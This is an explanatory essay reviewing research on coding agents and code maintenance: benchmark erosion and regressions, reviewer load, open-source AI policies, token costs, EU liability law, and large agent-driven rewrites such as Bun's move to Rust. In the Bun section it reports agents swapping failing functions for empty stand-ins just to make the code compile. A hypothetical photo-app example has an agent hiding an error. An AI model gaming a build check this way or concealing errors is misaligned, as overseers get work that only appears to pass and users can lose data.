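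None of the 15 models completed a whole program. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the 196 stages. That score counts the tests from all earlier stages, so one early mistake can make later stages fail too. Without those earlier tests, GPT-5.5's score is 28.1%. As the programs grew, the pass rate on error-handling tests fell from 80.1% to 62.2%, and the average cost of a stage more than doubled.

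These trends look like the effects of accumulating debt, but the later stages may simply be harder. Orlanski and colleagues didn't run those stages starting from clean code written by somebody else, a comparison that both CodeThread and SWE-Maintain make.

They did measure how the code itself changed. One measure, erosion, shows how far complexity is concentrated in functions that are already complicated. Each function gets a weight:

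weight = number of independent routes through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten such routes. Suppose a program has one function with 20 routes and 100 lines, which weighs 200, and ten functions that each have 4 routes and 25 lines and weigh 20. Its erosion is 200 ÷ 400, or 50%. If an agent builds the next feature by adding 5 routes and 44 lines to the large function, that function's weight rises to 300 and erosion rises to 60%.

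Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' sequences, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 human-maintained Python projects. It averaged 68% in the agents' code and 34% in the human projects. In one sequence, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240, partly by writing the same pair of branches for each of seven options. The comparison is loose because the human projects were mostly established ones with different purposes, and nobody asked human programmers to write these 36 programs.

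It is also unclear whether erosion made the agents fail. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of wordy and overcomplicated patterns, average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of stages that passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. If erosion had been the main obstacle, reducing it this much should have helped. The instruction may itself have done harm, for instance by drawing effort away from correctness. But *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared six pairs of cleaner and messier code on 33 tasks and found no difference in whether agents finished, although cleaner code did reduce the footprint of their work. Together with the weak results for complexity in CodeThread, these findings suggest that agents can cope with code that people would find unpleasant.

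*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on existing projects instead. In each of 100 tasks, agents try to bring an old version of a project up to the standard of a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits later. (The published collection has since grown to 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).) An "architect" agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, then a "programmer" agent changes the code. This cycle repeats up to 20 times.

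Most of the 20 models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half. But Chen and colleagues did not let the programmer run tests, which agents normally do before they finish. They also counted a regression if a single test broke in any round, even if the agents fixed it in the next. The figures therefore measure how often models break code when they can't run tests, and probably exaggerate how often an agent that can run them would leave code broken.

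Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for only 12 of the 20 models. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents finish the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones. If so, the rise is weak evidence of technical debt. Newer models consistently did better than older ones from the same company. On the tasks they solved, most models followed surface rules such as naming and line length better than the developers had, but all 20 did worse on an index that takes complexity into account. SWE-CI doesn't run the later rounds from the developers' code, so it can't show whether that complexity caused any of the regressions.

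### People who inherit the code

Agents did all of the later work in these experiments. The results may differ for people, since they read code more slowly but may remember constraints that nobody wrote down.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run in late 2024, before coding agents were common, with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a deliberately poor recipe website, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned each of the other developers one of the resulting versions and asked them to add a filter for cost per serving, without AI.

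The 75 people who finished this second task produced the following results:

| | Building on AI-assisted code | Building on code written without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth score (out of 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of code that tests ran | 70% | 70% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Even the time difference, which looks substantial, could easily be due to chance, because times ranged from under half an hour to 13 hours. When the original code came from habitual AI users, later changes were an estimated 12% faster, with a range from 45% faster to 32% slower. The experiment therefore gives no sign that AI assistance made the code harder to extend, but it can't exclude a sizeable effect either way. However, people who built on AI-assisted code made an already complex function worse in 55% of cases, compared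 with 31% for the others.

Borg works for CodeScene, which sells the CodeHealth measure, though the completion times don't depend on that measure. Only a third of the people assigned to the second task finished it, and they may have been more capable or more patient than the rest. The instructions for the first task asked for code that was easy to read and maintain, a requirement that many real requests to an agent leave out.

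The experiment is now mostly of historical interest because none of its participants gave the whole task to an autonomous agent. They typically used GitHub Copilot to complete lines of code or asked ChatGPT for help, so a developer had usually thought about each part of the code that the second group received.

A more recent experiment, *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), had people write code with or without a coding agent and then extend their own code without one. Those who had used an agent did better on the extension overall, but worse once the researchers adjusted for how well the first version worked. Agents seem to have given people better initial code without a better understanding of it. The adjustment is hard to interpret, though, because people who got a first version working without an agent were probably stronger programmers. The experiment also doesn't show how well someone else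 could extend the code, since everyone extended their own.

CodeThread could in principle test whether people find agent-written code harder to change than code that other people wrote, by having developers attempt the second-stage tasks on both versions. Patel and colleagues left this out because they would have had to recruit many developers, some of whom would know the projects better than others. Without such an experiment on current agents, there is almost no direct evidence on the question.

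## Who pays to maintain code that agents write?

On GitHub, people still seem to do most of the later work on files that agents create. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) counts the commits to 508 files that agents created in 100 fairly popular projects, and to 508 files that people created in the same projects at around the same time. The counts run to the end of January 2026, at least six months after each file was created.

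| Later commits | Files created by agents | Files created by people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1,543 | 1,695 |
| Share made by people | 83% | 93% |
| Bug fixes | 181 | 284 |
| New features | 336 | 256 |
| Documentation only | 166 | 275 |

The agents' files had 9% fewer later commits and 36% fewer bug fixes. The gap in commits was widest in the first month and had narrowed by the fourth. The split between fixes and features is approximate because a program sorted the commits by type, and it typically labels about 78% of them correctly.

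Agents' files may have received fewer fixes because the agents wrote good code, because nobody runs the files, or because people find the code hard to understand and leave it alone. Sawada and colleagues raise the last two possibilities. The agents' files gained features 31% more often than people's, which is some evidence against both, because people are unlikely to add features to code they don't use or are afraid to touch. Developers may also have given agents the less important files. If people write the payment code and agents write the example pages, people's files will need more fixes however well they are written. Xia and Miller, who followed individual lines instead of whole files, found that bug fixes changed or deleted agents' lines more often than people's, so it's too early to conclude that agents' code needs less repair.

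The 83% is probably too high. Sawada and colleagues counted a commit as an agent's only if it came from the agent's own account, but developers who run an agent on their own computers often commit its work under their own names. The study left out Codex for this reason. In Xia and Miller's more recent data, agents did nearly half of the bug fixing on lines that agents had written.

### The load on reviewers

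Maintainers also have to review what other people submit. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied this burden after GitHub Copilot's limited preview in June 2021, when the tool suggested code as a programmer typed. The preview officially supported five programming languages, so they compared contributors to Microsoft's open-source projects who used those languages with contributors who used others. Core developers, the quarter with the most commits before the preview, reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits. The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits.

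In a study now mainly of historical interest, Xu and colleagues conclude that reviewing took experienced developers away from writing code, but their results don't fit this very well. They estimate that each core developer did about 10 more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits. For reviewing to explain the whole drop, each extra review would have had to take as long as about 16 commits. The rise in core developers' reviews relative to everyone else's was also only weakly significant, and the researchers couldn't see who had Copilot.

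*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more detailed record of the company mentioned earlier, where AI tools roughly doubled both the pull requests per engineer and the load on each reviewer. The paper draws on the company's records on 802 developers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

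| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment that a person wrote | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by the end of the year. At these rates, the number with a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, roughly the same number per reviewer as before. The number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Reviewers handled the extra load mostly by approving more pull requests without comment.

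Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, so there is no sign of a sudden fall in quality. But He and colleagues had no data on incidents or on how hard the code was to change later. A project that lost its currency check this way would have had no reason to revert anything for months.

### Open-source projects set conditions

A company that skips reviews has to deal with the consequences itself. In open source, a stranger can use an agent to write code, submit it to a project and never return. Volunteers then have to review the code and, if they accept it, maintain it.

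*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect on 294 popular projects. "AI slop" is low-quality material mass-produced with AI, and a DDoS attack floods a server with requests until it stops working. The researchers used the projects' activity in 2023 and 2024 to forecast 2025, then compared the forecast with what happened. Projects received 6.8% more pull requests than expected. They merged roughly two fifths of the pull requests from one-time contributors, 18% below the expected share of roughly half.

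These averages don't look much like a flood of pull requests. One-time contributors sent about 25 more a week than forecast across all 294 projects, or one extra per project every 12 weeks. Repeat contributors accounted for almost all of the total increase. The forecast also can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in 2025. The lower acceptance rate is stronger evidence of a problem, although it may reflect stricter reviewing as well as worse submissions.

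Some projects have fared much worse than average. The cURL project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, had paid people for six years to report security flaws. According to Afroz and colleagues, it ended the programme in January 2026 after AI-generated reports reduced the share of valid ones from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty. They also quote a complaint from a blog post that rejecting AI-generated pull requests "takes more time than just writing the code".

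Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found AI policies in 245 of the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub. They also collected policies from 36 other well-known projects and organisations.

| Rule | Share of the 281 policies |
| --- | --- |
| Allows or encourages AI in code contributions | 83.3% |
| Forbids AI in code contributions | 14.9% |
| Requires a person to review, understand or test the work | 67.3% |
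| Requires contributors to disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| Holds the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |

Ghostty, a terminal program, requires contributors to disclose AI use and understand the code they submit, and it penalises low-effort AI work. The Linux kernel requires a person to sign off on each AI-assisted contribution and asks for an "Assisted-by" tag. Rules vary so much that following one project's can mean breaking another's. For example, some projects forbid the co-author line that certain agents add by default. The rules are also new. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 separate policy files, of which 84 date from 2026. Projects have already revised about half of all 92.

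In the earlier cost-share model, these rules raise the contributor's share of the cost before the merge. Someone who has to read, test and explain an agent's work can't send twenty pull requests in an evening. The rules have less effect on the contributor's share in the years after the merge, because a project can't force a volunteer to come back and repair the code.

Maintainers can always refuse the code, and many policies provide for this. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against AI slop, of which 48% involved closing pull requests aggressively, 21% banning or blocking users, and 14% forbidding fully autonomous agents. But refusing strangers hurts projects in the long term, because today's newcomers include the people who might otherwise become maintainers. One organiser told a mailing list for open-source mentors that their group had blocked contributors for the first time in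 ten years.

Automating the reviews may not keep newcomers either. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that projects using GitHub Copilot's reviewer received more pull requests in the first few months after adopting it, but eventually fewer than comparable projects without it. The AI reviewer did make reviewing less mentally demanding for maintainers.

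### The operator's computing bill

Whoever runs an agent pays for its tokens, and badly maintained code can make it use more of them. Trivedi and Schmitt measured how many more in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, the comparison mentioned earlier. They used six pairs of code versions. The two versions in each pair behaved the same, but one had far fewer SonarQube warnings. Agents created three of the pairs by making clean code worse and the other three by tidying messy code. Claude Code attempted each of the 33 tasks ten times on each version, for 660 trials.

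The agent passed about 91% of the hidden tests on the clean code and 92% on the messy code. But on the clean code it read 7.1% fewer tokens, produced 8.5% fewer, and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

The effect varied a lot between tasks. The agent read fewer tokens on the clean version in 16 tasks and more in 11, excluding six simple tasks that served as a check. In one codebase, the tidying had split two functions of several hundred lines into short helpers with descriptive names. A task there took 35% fewer input tokens because the agent could search for the right helper by name. In another codebase, the tidying had added helpers around the main logic without simplifying it, and a task took 8% more input tokens.

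*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* covers 465 pull requests written by agents. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues had four AI agents review each pull request and a fifth make the repairs, and they repeated this process with three models. They registered their main analysis before reading the results. For pull requests of the same size, each extra point on the ten-point CodeHealth scale was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the model. A typical healthy pull request used 91,000 to 360,000 fewer tokens than a typical unhealthy one.

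The agents wrote about as many comments on unhealthy code as on healthy code, but used more tokens per comment on the unhealthy code. The link between CodeHealth and tokens disappeared once the researchers adjusted for file size. The median file was 2,146 lines long in the unhealthy group and 128 in the healthy one. The researchers believe that long files are part of what makes code unhealthy, which is reasonable, since splitting up a tangled file usually makes it shorter. But a long table of data would also take more tokens to read, without being badly designed. The study supports splitting up large files more than it supports raising the CodeHealth score by other means.

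*Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (Wirdemann, Borg and colleagues, 2026) counted the tokens in nearly 25,000 solutions to programming contests. The lowest-scoring files had 45% more tokens than the near-perfect ones in Java and 44% more in C++. Among files with the same number of lines, lower scores still went with more tokens in Java and C++, but the link essentially vanished in Python. These are small programs, so the result may not apply to the large codebases that agents work on.

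All three studies have links to companies that sell tools for measuring code quality. Trivedi and Schmitt both work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, and three of their six codebases came from inside the company. Borg and Tornhill, the CodeScene employees mentioned earlier, co-wrote the study on contest programs, and Borg also co-wrote the remaining one. Registering the analysis in advance made it harder to pick a favourable result, and the researchers published the adjustment for file size even though it weakened their case.

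### Would the savings pay for upkeep?

Trivedi and Schmitt cite an average of about 4 million tokens for one task from a standard benchmark. If tokens cost $3 per million and clean code saves 7% of them, each task uses 280,000 fewer tokens and costs 84 cents less. If tidying the codebase takes a programmer two weeks and costs $8,000, an operator that runs 1,000 tasks a month recovers the money in under ten months, while one that runs 100 needs about eight years. Both would probably wait longer, because vendors charge less for text that a model has recently read and new work can make the code messy again.

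The saving is also hard to notice. When Claude Code repeated the same task on the same code ten times, the most expensive attempt typically read about 2.5 times as many tokens as the cheapest. A manager looking at a monthly bill could easily miss a 7% difference amid that much variation, and with a flat subscription the bill may not change at all. This is changing as vendors start charging by use. Wirdemann and colleagues note that GitHub Copilot did so in June 2026.

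Saving people's time is a much better reason to keep code tidy than saving tokens. If a reviewer paid 60 dollars an hour needs ten extra minutes to read messy code, that costs 10 dollars, about twelve times what tidy code would save in tokens. A large operator might demand upkeep to lower its token bill, but most operators would need some other reason.

The token bill is a particularly poor incentive to keep safety conventions. An agent reads the two-line currency check each time it works on the billing function, and a regression test takes tokens to write and run. An operator that cared only about the cost of the next task would have a small reason to remove both.

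### What the seller owes under EU law

Governments can assign some of these costs to whoever sells the software. The European Union adopted two laws in 2024 that do this, the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) and a revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853). Neither makes an exception for code that an agent wrote. In early December 2026, only part of the first applies to sellers:

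| Date | Law | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | manufacturers must report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive | the new liability rules cover products that reach the market after this date |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | the remaining duties, including secure design, vulnerability handling and support periods |

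The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices on the EU market. Its duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, the company that markets a product under its own name after developing it or having someone else develop it. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to keep a list of a product's software components, test its security regularly and fix vulnerabilities without delay, normally with free updates.

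Manufacturers will have to do this throughout a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. The period must be at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years. Fines for the most serious violations can reach 15 million euros or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Products on the market before December 2027 are exempt from the new duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that. The exemption doesn't extend to the reporting duty, which covers these products now.

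A firm that sells agent-written software will therefore have to pay for security repairs in the fourth year, even if the programmer who ran the agent left in the first. This gives the firm a reason to want code that is easy to repair, though the reason may be weak if agents also make repairs cheap.

The Product Liability Directive deals with harm that has already happened. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the product didn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, a court must presume that it was defective unless the manufacturer shows otherwise.

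Manufacturers can often avoid liability by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. They lose that defence if the defect comes from a software update under their control, or from their failure to supply an update the product needed to stay safe. The right to compensation usually expires ten years after the product reached the market.

The directive would cover some breaches of ordinary safety conventions. Suppose a photo app can't reach its storage, returns an empty list instead of an error, and then deletes a customer's backups to match the list. The directive covers the destruction of data that people don't use for professional purposes, so the customer could claim compensation for the photos from the app's maker, even if an agent had hidden the error and nobody at the company knew.

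People who develop open-source software outside any commercial activity have neither the manufacturer's duties under the Cyber Resilience Act nor liability under the directive. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties under the Act, such as keeping a security policy, and don't face its fines. A company that builds the same software into a product it sells takes on both the duties and the liability. It must also check the components it uses, tell their maintainers about any vulnerabilities it finds, and share any fixes it develops. These fixes could help maintainers, but someone still has to review any that agents write.

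The laws leave out much of what safety conventions protect. Even if the firm in the billing example and its customer were both in the EU, neither law would cover the 10,000-dollar charge. The firm uses its billing software itself and doesn't sell it, and a missing currency check isn't a security vulnerability unless an attacker can exploit it. The directive also excludes purely financial losses. The customer could probably recover the money under ordinary contract law, and the firm would then have to refund the charge and apologize.

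## Do the conventions still matter if software can be rewritten cheaply?

Bad code would cost its owners far less if agents could repair or replace it cheaply. In 2000, the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting a program from scratch "the single worst strategic mistake" a software company could make, and for decades most programmers agreed. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that agents have made this advice outdated.

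### The case for cheap rewriting

Engineer's Codex, a pseudonymous developer who works on a widely used agent, believes that many good practices exist because writing software used to be expensive. For example, reusing code was often cheaper than maintaining two versions. Shopify built its iPhone and Android apps from shared code, but is now rewriting them as separate codebases because it thinks the better performance is worth the extra upkeep.

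Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the Ghostty terminal, made a similar point about programming languages in a comment that Willison posted in May 2026. Projects used to be stuck with their choice of language for years. Hashimoto called Rust "expendable" and thinks that Bun, which agents had just translated from the language Zig into Rust, could now move to almost any language in a week or two.

Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard* applies the idea to technical debt. For 18 months, Cloudflare's users relied on an awkward workaround to run Next.js, a framework for building websites. Teams normally live with such debt because a rewrite costs too much, but Cloudflare had agents rebuild the framework.

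*What's in a codebase?* (2026) compares agents to compilers. C programmers rarely care about the machine instructions their compiler produces, because they can regenerate them at any time. If an agent could turn a specification into a program just as reliably, the program would be just as disposable, and nobody would need to keep it tidy. The essay ends with doubt that anyone could write a complete enough specification.

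The argument works well for the shop that pasted its free-delivery rule into five places. If agents worked 40 times faster, each correction would take an extra four minutes instead of two and a half hours, and merging the copies would take six minutes instead of four hours, so it would hardly matter to the shop whether it merged them.

### Bun: 535,000 lines in 11 days

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, where programmers have to release memory themselves. They sometimes forgot to, or released the same memory twice, so Bun leaked memory or crashed. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model he used for the rewrite.

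Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents also drew up a table of how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time worked through all 1,448. Two more agents reviewed each change, looking for reasons it was wrong. But when Sumner asked for code that compiled, agents began replacing the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, and he had to change the instructions.

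Bun already had about 60,000 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks on Linux. The tests were written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they worked on the new version too. Jarred Sumner merged the rewrite once every test passed on all six platforms. He later wrote in an online discussion that the merge had deleted no test files and removed no checks from existing tests.

By July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions that the rewrite caused. These are four of them:

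| Old version | Rewritten version, before repair |
| --- | --- |
| Ignored a leftover byte at the end of some text | Crashed |
| Had room for 8.4 million file names | Had room for 270,272, too few for some real projects |
| Updated a list of files inside an internal check | Left out the check in released versions, and the update with it |
| Printed the package name "oxfmt" | Printed "oxfmtr" |

The file-name limit was low because an agent had used a placeholder. A comment beside it said to replace the number later, but nobody did, and no test used enough files to reveal the problem.

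The rewrite also fixed 128 bugs. After 2,000 builds of a small project, the old version was using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609. Prisma, which hosts customers' programs, had found that Bun's database connections failed without an error message after a program had been asleep for a while. Prisma told Sumner that the new version passed the same test. Rust also releases memory automatically in most cases, so the team relies less on programmers remembering to do it. A cheap rewrite can therefore strengthen a convention by moving a project to a language that enforces it.

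The 11 days covered only part of the work. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began feeding random input to Bun's parsers (the parts that read code and data files), which led to about 15 further fixes. *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), the first stable release, came 14 weeks after the merge, although it also contained many new features. Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026) listed fixes for another 202 issues. Some of these issues may predate the rewrite, so the number is a poor measure of how much trouble the rewrite caused.

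In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely Orosz thinks other teams could do a similar rewrite if they have an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests and a large budget for tokens. The first two depend heavily on earlier maintenance.

### GitHub: one component at a time

GitHub's Copilot runtime is the software that manages its agent's sessions, tools and calls to AI models. In about 14.5 weeks, agents translated it from TypeScript into more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the project, describes it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) and estimates that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) points out that teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other software,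 and that no person read all 800,000 lines.

The old runtime served as the specification. Toub's team replaced one component per pull request, whereas Sumner had replaced everything at once. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests. For the component that coordinates sessions, 15 agent sessions ran on separate branches. According to Downie's *Making the migration affordable* (2026), the project's existing end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole program as a user would, ran against the new code throughout.

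GitHub shipped 135 releases during the migration, more than one a day. If a release broke something, only a few recent changes could be responsible. Downie mentions no regressions, but a change this large almost certainly caused some. In August, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot's command-line tool was running on the new runtime, while its terminal interface remained in TypeScript. A few months of use is too little to show how hard the new code is to maintain.

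The tokens cost about $165,000 for Bun and $120,000 for GitHub, or roughly 21 and 15 cents per line of new code. These figures exclude staff pay, and both companies have reason to publicise their successes because they sell coding agents. Even so, few companies could have had this much code rewritten by hand for several times the price.

But replacing a program doesn't end its maintenance. In November 2026, Willison quoted Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, on several attempts to have agents rewrite curl in Rust. The agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks. Meanwhile, curl's own developers fixed just over 200 bugs, and none of the rewrites included those fixes. Agents could translate the fixes too, but somebody would have to keep paying for that work and checking the results.

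### What can a rewrite preserve?

An agent can learn what a program should do from its tests, documents, comments and existing code, and it can fall back on habits from its training. If none of these covers a behaviour, the rewritten program will have it only by luck. Engineer's Codex concedes that agents tend to miss an old system's hidden behaviour.

Hyrum's Law makes this a bigger problem for popular software. If users come to depend on everything they can observe, a rewrite has to preserve far more than the developers promised or tested. Downie ran into this when he moved DasBlog, a blogging program, to a new framework by hand. Old web addresses had to keep working because other sites linked to them, and users had to be able to log in with their existing passwords.

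One could reply that the old code is a complete record of what the program does. Bun's agents could read each old file, which probably helps explain why the team found only 19 regressions in half a million lines. A team can also run both versions on the same input. When Ladybird, a web browser project, used agents to translate one of its components into Rust, its developer required byte-for-byte identical output. Willison quotes him reporting no regressions in about 25,000 lines.

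Testing on past invoices would not have exposed the lost currency check, but running both versions of the billing function on random records, some with no currency, would have exposed it almost immediately. The team would still have to decide whether the original error message was a protection or a nuisance. People also don't always want an exact copy, which in Bun's case would have kept 128 bugs.

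Recorded reasons help here. One of Bun's tests gave a parser 25,000 nested levels of data and expected an error. The Rust version needed less memory per level and read the data successfully, so the test failed. The test was named for its purpose, which was to check that very deep nesting produces an error instead of a crash, and the developers raised the depth to 200,000 levels. Without that record, deleting the test might have looked just as sensible.

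Repeated rewriting makes unrecorded behaviour even less likely to survive. Suppose a team has agents rebuild its program from a specification every week, and each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping a check that the specification and tests don't mention. The chance that the check survives *n* rewrites is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below one half after 14. The team would probably lose the check in a little over three months, unless it added a regression test to cover it.

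### Saving labour, carrying information and limiting damage

Tidy structure mainly saves labour. Tests and recorded reasons carry information about what a program should do and why. Input and permission checks limit the damage when something goes wrong. Cheap rewriting affects these differently, as a simple formula shows:

cost of skipping a convention = *r* × *L* + *p* × *D*

Here *L* is the cost of the extra labour later, *r* is the share of that cost that remains when agents do the work, *p* is the chance of damage before anyone notices the problem, and *D* is the size of the damage.

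Suppose a programmer costs 60 dollars an hour and the shop corrects its five copies of the delivery rule four times, at two and a half extra hours each. Skipping the currency check leads to only two hours of repair work but also carries a 5% chance of a 10,000-dollar loss. If agents do the labour at a fortieth of the cost, the figures are:

| | Labour | Expected damage | Total without agents | Total with agents |
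| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five copies of the delivery rule | $600 | $0 | $600 | $15 |
| No currency check | $120 | $500 | $620 | $503 |

The two shortcuts cost about the same before agents, but with agents the missing check costs more than 30 times as much as the copies. Few conventions fit neatly into one group, though. For example, the copies can also do damage if somebody misses the one in the refund calculator.

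| Convention | Main benefit | Effect of cheap rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tidy structure | saves labour | less necessary |
| Defining a thing once | saves labour and keeps behaviour consistent | somewhat less necessary |
| Removing dead code | saves labour and prevents accidents | somewhat less necessary |
| Regression tests | carry information | more necessary |
| Recording reasons | carries information | more necessary |
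| Reporting errors | carries information and limits damage | as necessary as before |
| Input and permission checks | limit damage | as necessary as before, and easier to lose |

Tests become more valuable because they make it possible to replace the rest of the code. Chacon built Grit, a new version of the version-control program Git, by having agents work until their code passed Git's own suite of more than 42,000 tests. *What's in a codebase?* reports that some companies are considering removing tests from the code they publish, because a competitor's agents could use them to rebuild the product.

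Tidy structure still has some value. Messy code raises an agent's token bill slightly, and *What's in a codebase?* gives an example where poor structure seems to have done more harm. Agents at Anthropic wrote a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, but it lacked clean internal divisions and, according to the essay, is unlikely to work on much else. People also need to understand the code. Sumner kept the new version of Bun very close to the old one so that his team could still maintain it. This preserved much of the team's "theory of the program", to use Naur's term.

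### From throwaway tools to payment systems

The argument that conventions matter less when software is easy to rewrite is strongest for throwaway tools. If somebody asks an agent for a script that draws one chart, and the chart looks wrong, they can ask for another script. Nobody else depends on the first one, so even a regression test would probably be a waste of time.

Some important software is fairly safe to rewrite. Browser components and version-control programs often come with thousands of tests, and developers can compare old and new versions on almost any input. A mistake in such software can affect millions of people, but the team has a good chance of catching it before release.

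Old business systems are much riskier to rewrite. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* criticises a Microsoft job advertisement that set the goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". The essay calls it dangerously naive to think that AI will let a few engineers modernise a multi-million-line codebase in months, and warns that board members in government and finance will believe it. Sumner worked faster than Microsoft's goal, so speed is no longer a good objection. But he had 60,000 tests and knew the program better than anyone, whereas a bank with a forty-year-old payment system may have poor tests and may have lost the people who understood it.

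Payment systems also change things outside the code. If the billing function overcharges a customer, rewriting it doesn't return the money or correct the firm's accounts. A missing permission check can be worse, because once a stranger has read a customer's bank statements, rewriting the program can't undo that.

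## What makes coding agents keep safety conventions?

Rewriting code later can't undo an overcharge or a leak, so developers need to catch a missing check before the code is used. They can write down their conventions for agents to read, automatically reject changes that break them, or have a person or another agent review each change. Researchers have measured the effects and costs of several such remedies, but have seldom tested them on input and permission checks.

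### Written instructions

Many repositories contain an instruction file for agents, usually named AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or copilot-instructions.md. The agent loads it at the start of each session, so nobody has to repeat the project's rules. The firm with the billing function might write, "Never guess a missing value. Stop and report an error." According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), the median project has 818 words of instructions, and 98.2% of projects with such files include at least one rule. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that about three quarters of the files analysed covered testing but only 14.8% covered security.

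In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction files help coding agents. Four agents attempted 300 tasks from popular projects that had no instruction files and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had committed one. Files written by the agents' own models raised the cost per task by 20% in the first set and 23% in the second. Success rates were 0.5 and 2 percentage points lower with these files, differences that could easily be chance. With developers' files, the success rate was 2.4 points higher than with no file, which could also be chance, but it was significantly higher than with model-written files. Developers' files raised the cost by as much as 19%.

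The agents generally did what the files asked. They ran more tests, and they used the tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise, so some of the extra cost paid for more careful work. But Gloaguen and colleagues measured success by whether the code passed its tests, so they could not have detected whether a file led an agent to keep a currency check that no test covered. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model-written file added about 20 cents to each task, which would be cheap if it prevented even an occasional wrong invoice.

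*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found that context files had no measurable effect on success, in 288 runs with two agents. In the near misses Khatri inspected, the agent made a mistake in logic or design that no fact in the file would have prevented. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. With that file loaded, Claude Code ran the full suite about 2.4 times per attempt, compared with 3.7 without it. A context file can therefore also lead an agent to test less, though in this case the agent mostly ran narrower tests instead.

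### Which rules do agents follow?

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, turned rules from real instruction files into small programs that check whether a commit obeys them. They found at least one relevant commit by an agent for 2,053 rules. Agents always obeyed 54.4% of these rules and never obeyed 37.3%. On average, agents obeyed rules about testing 49% of the time and rules about the details of the code 64% of the time.

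These figures are rough. Half of the rules had three or fewer relevant commits, and a manual check found that only 71% of the programs tested what the rule required. Voria and colleagues excluded rules that leave no trace in the code, such as "run the linter" (a static analysis tool). They also looked only at projects that had written each rule down, and agents would probably have obeyed some of the rules without being told.

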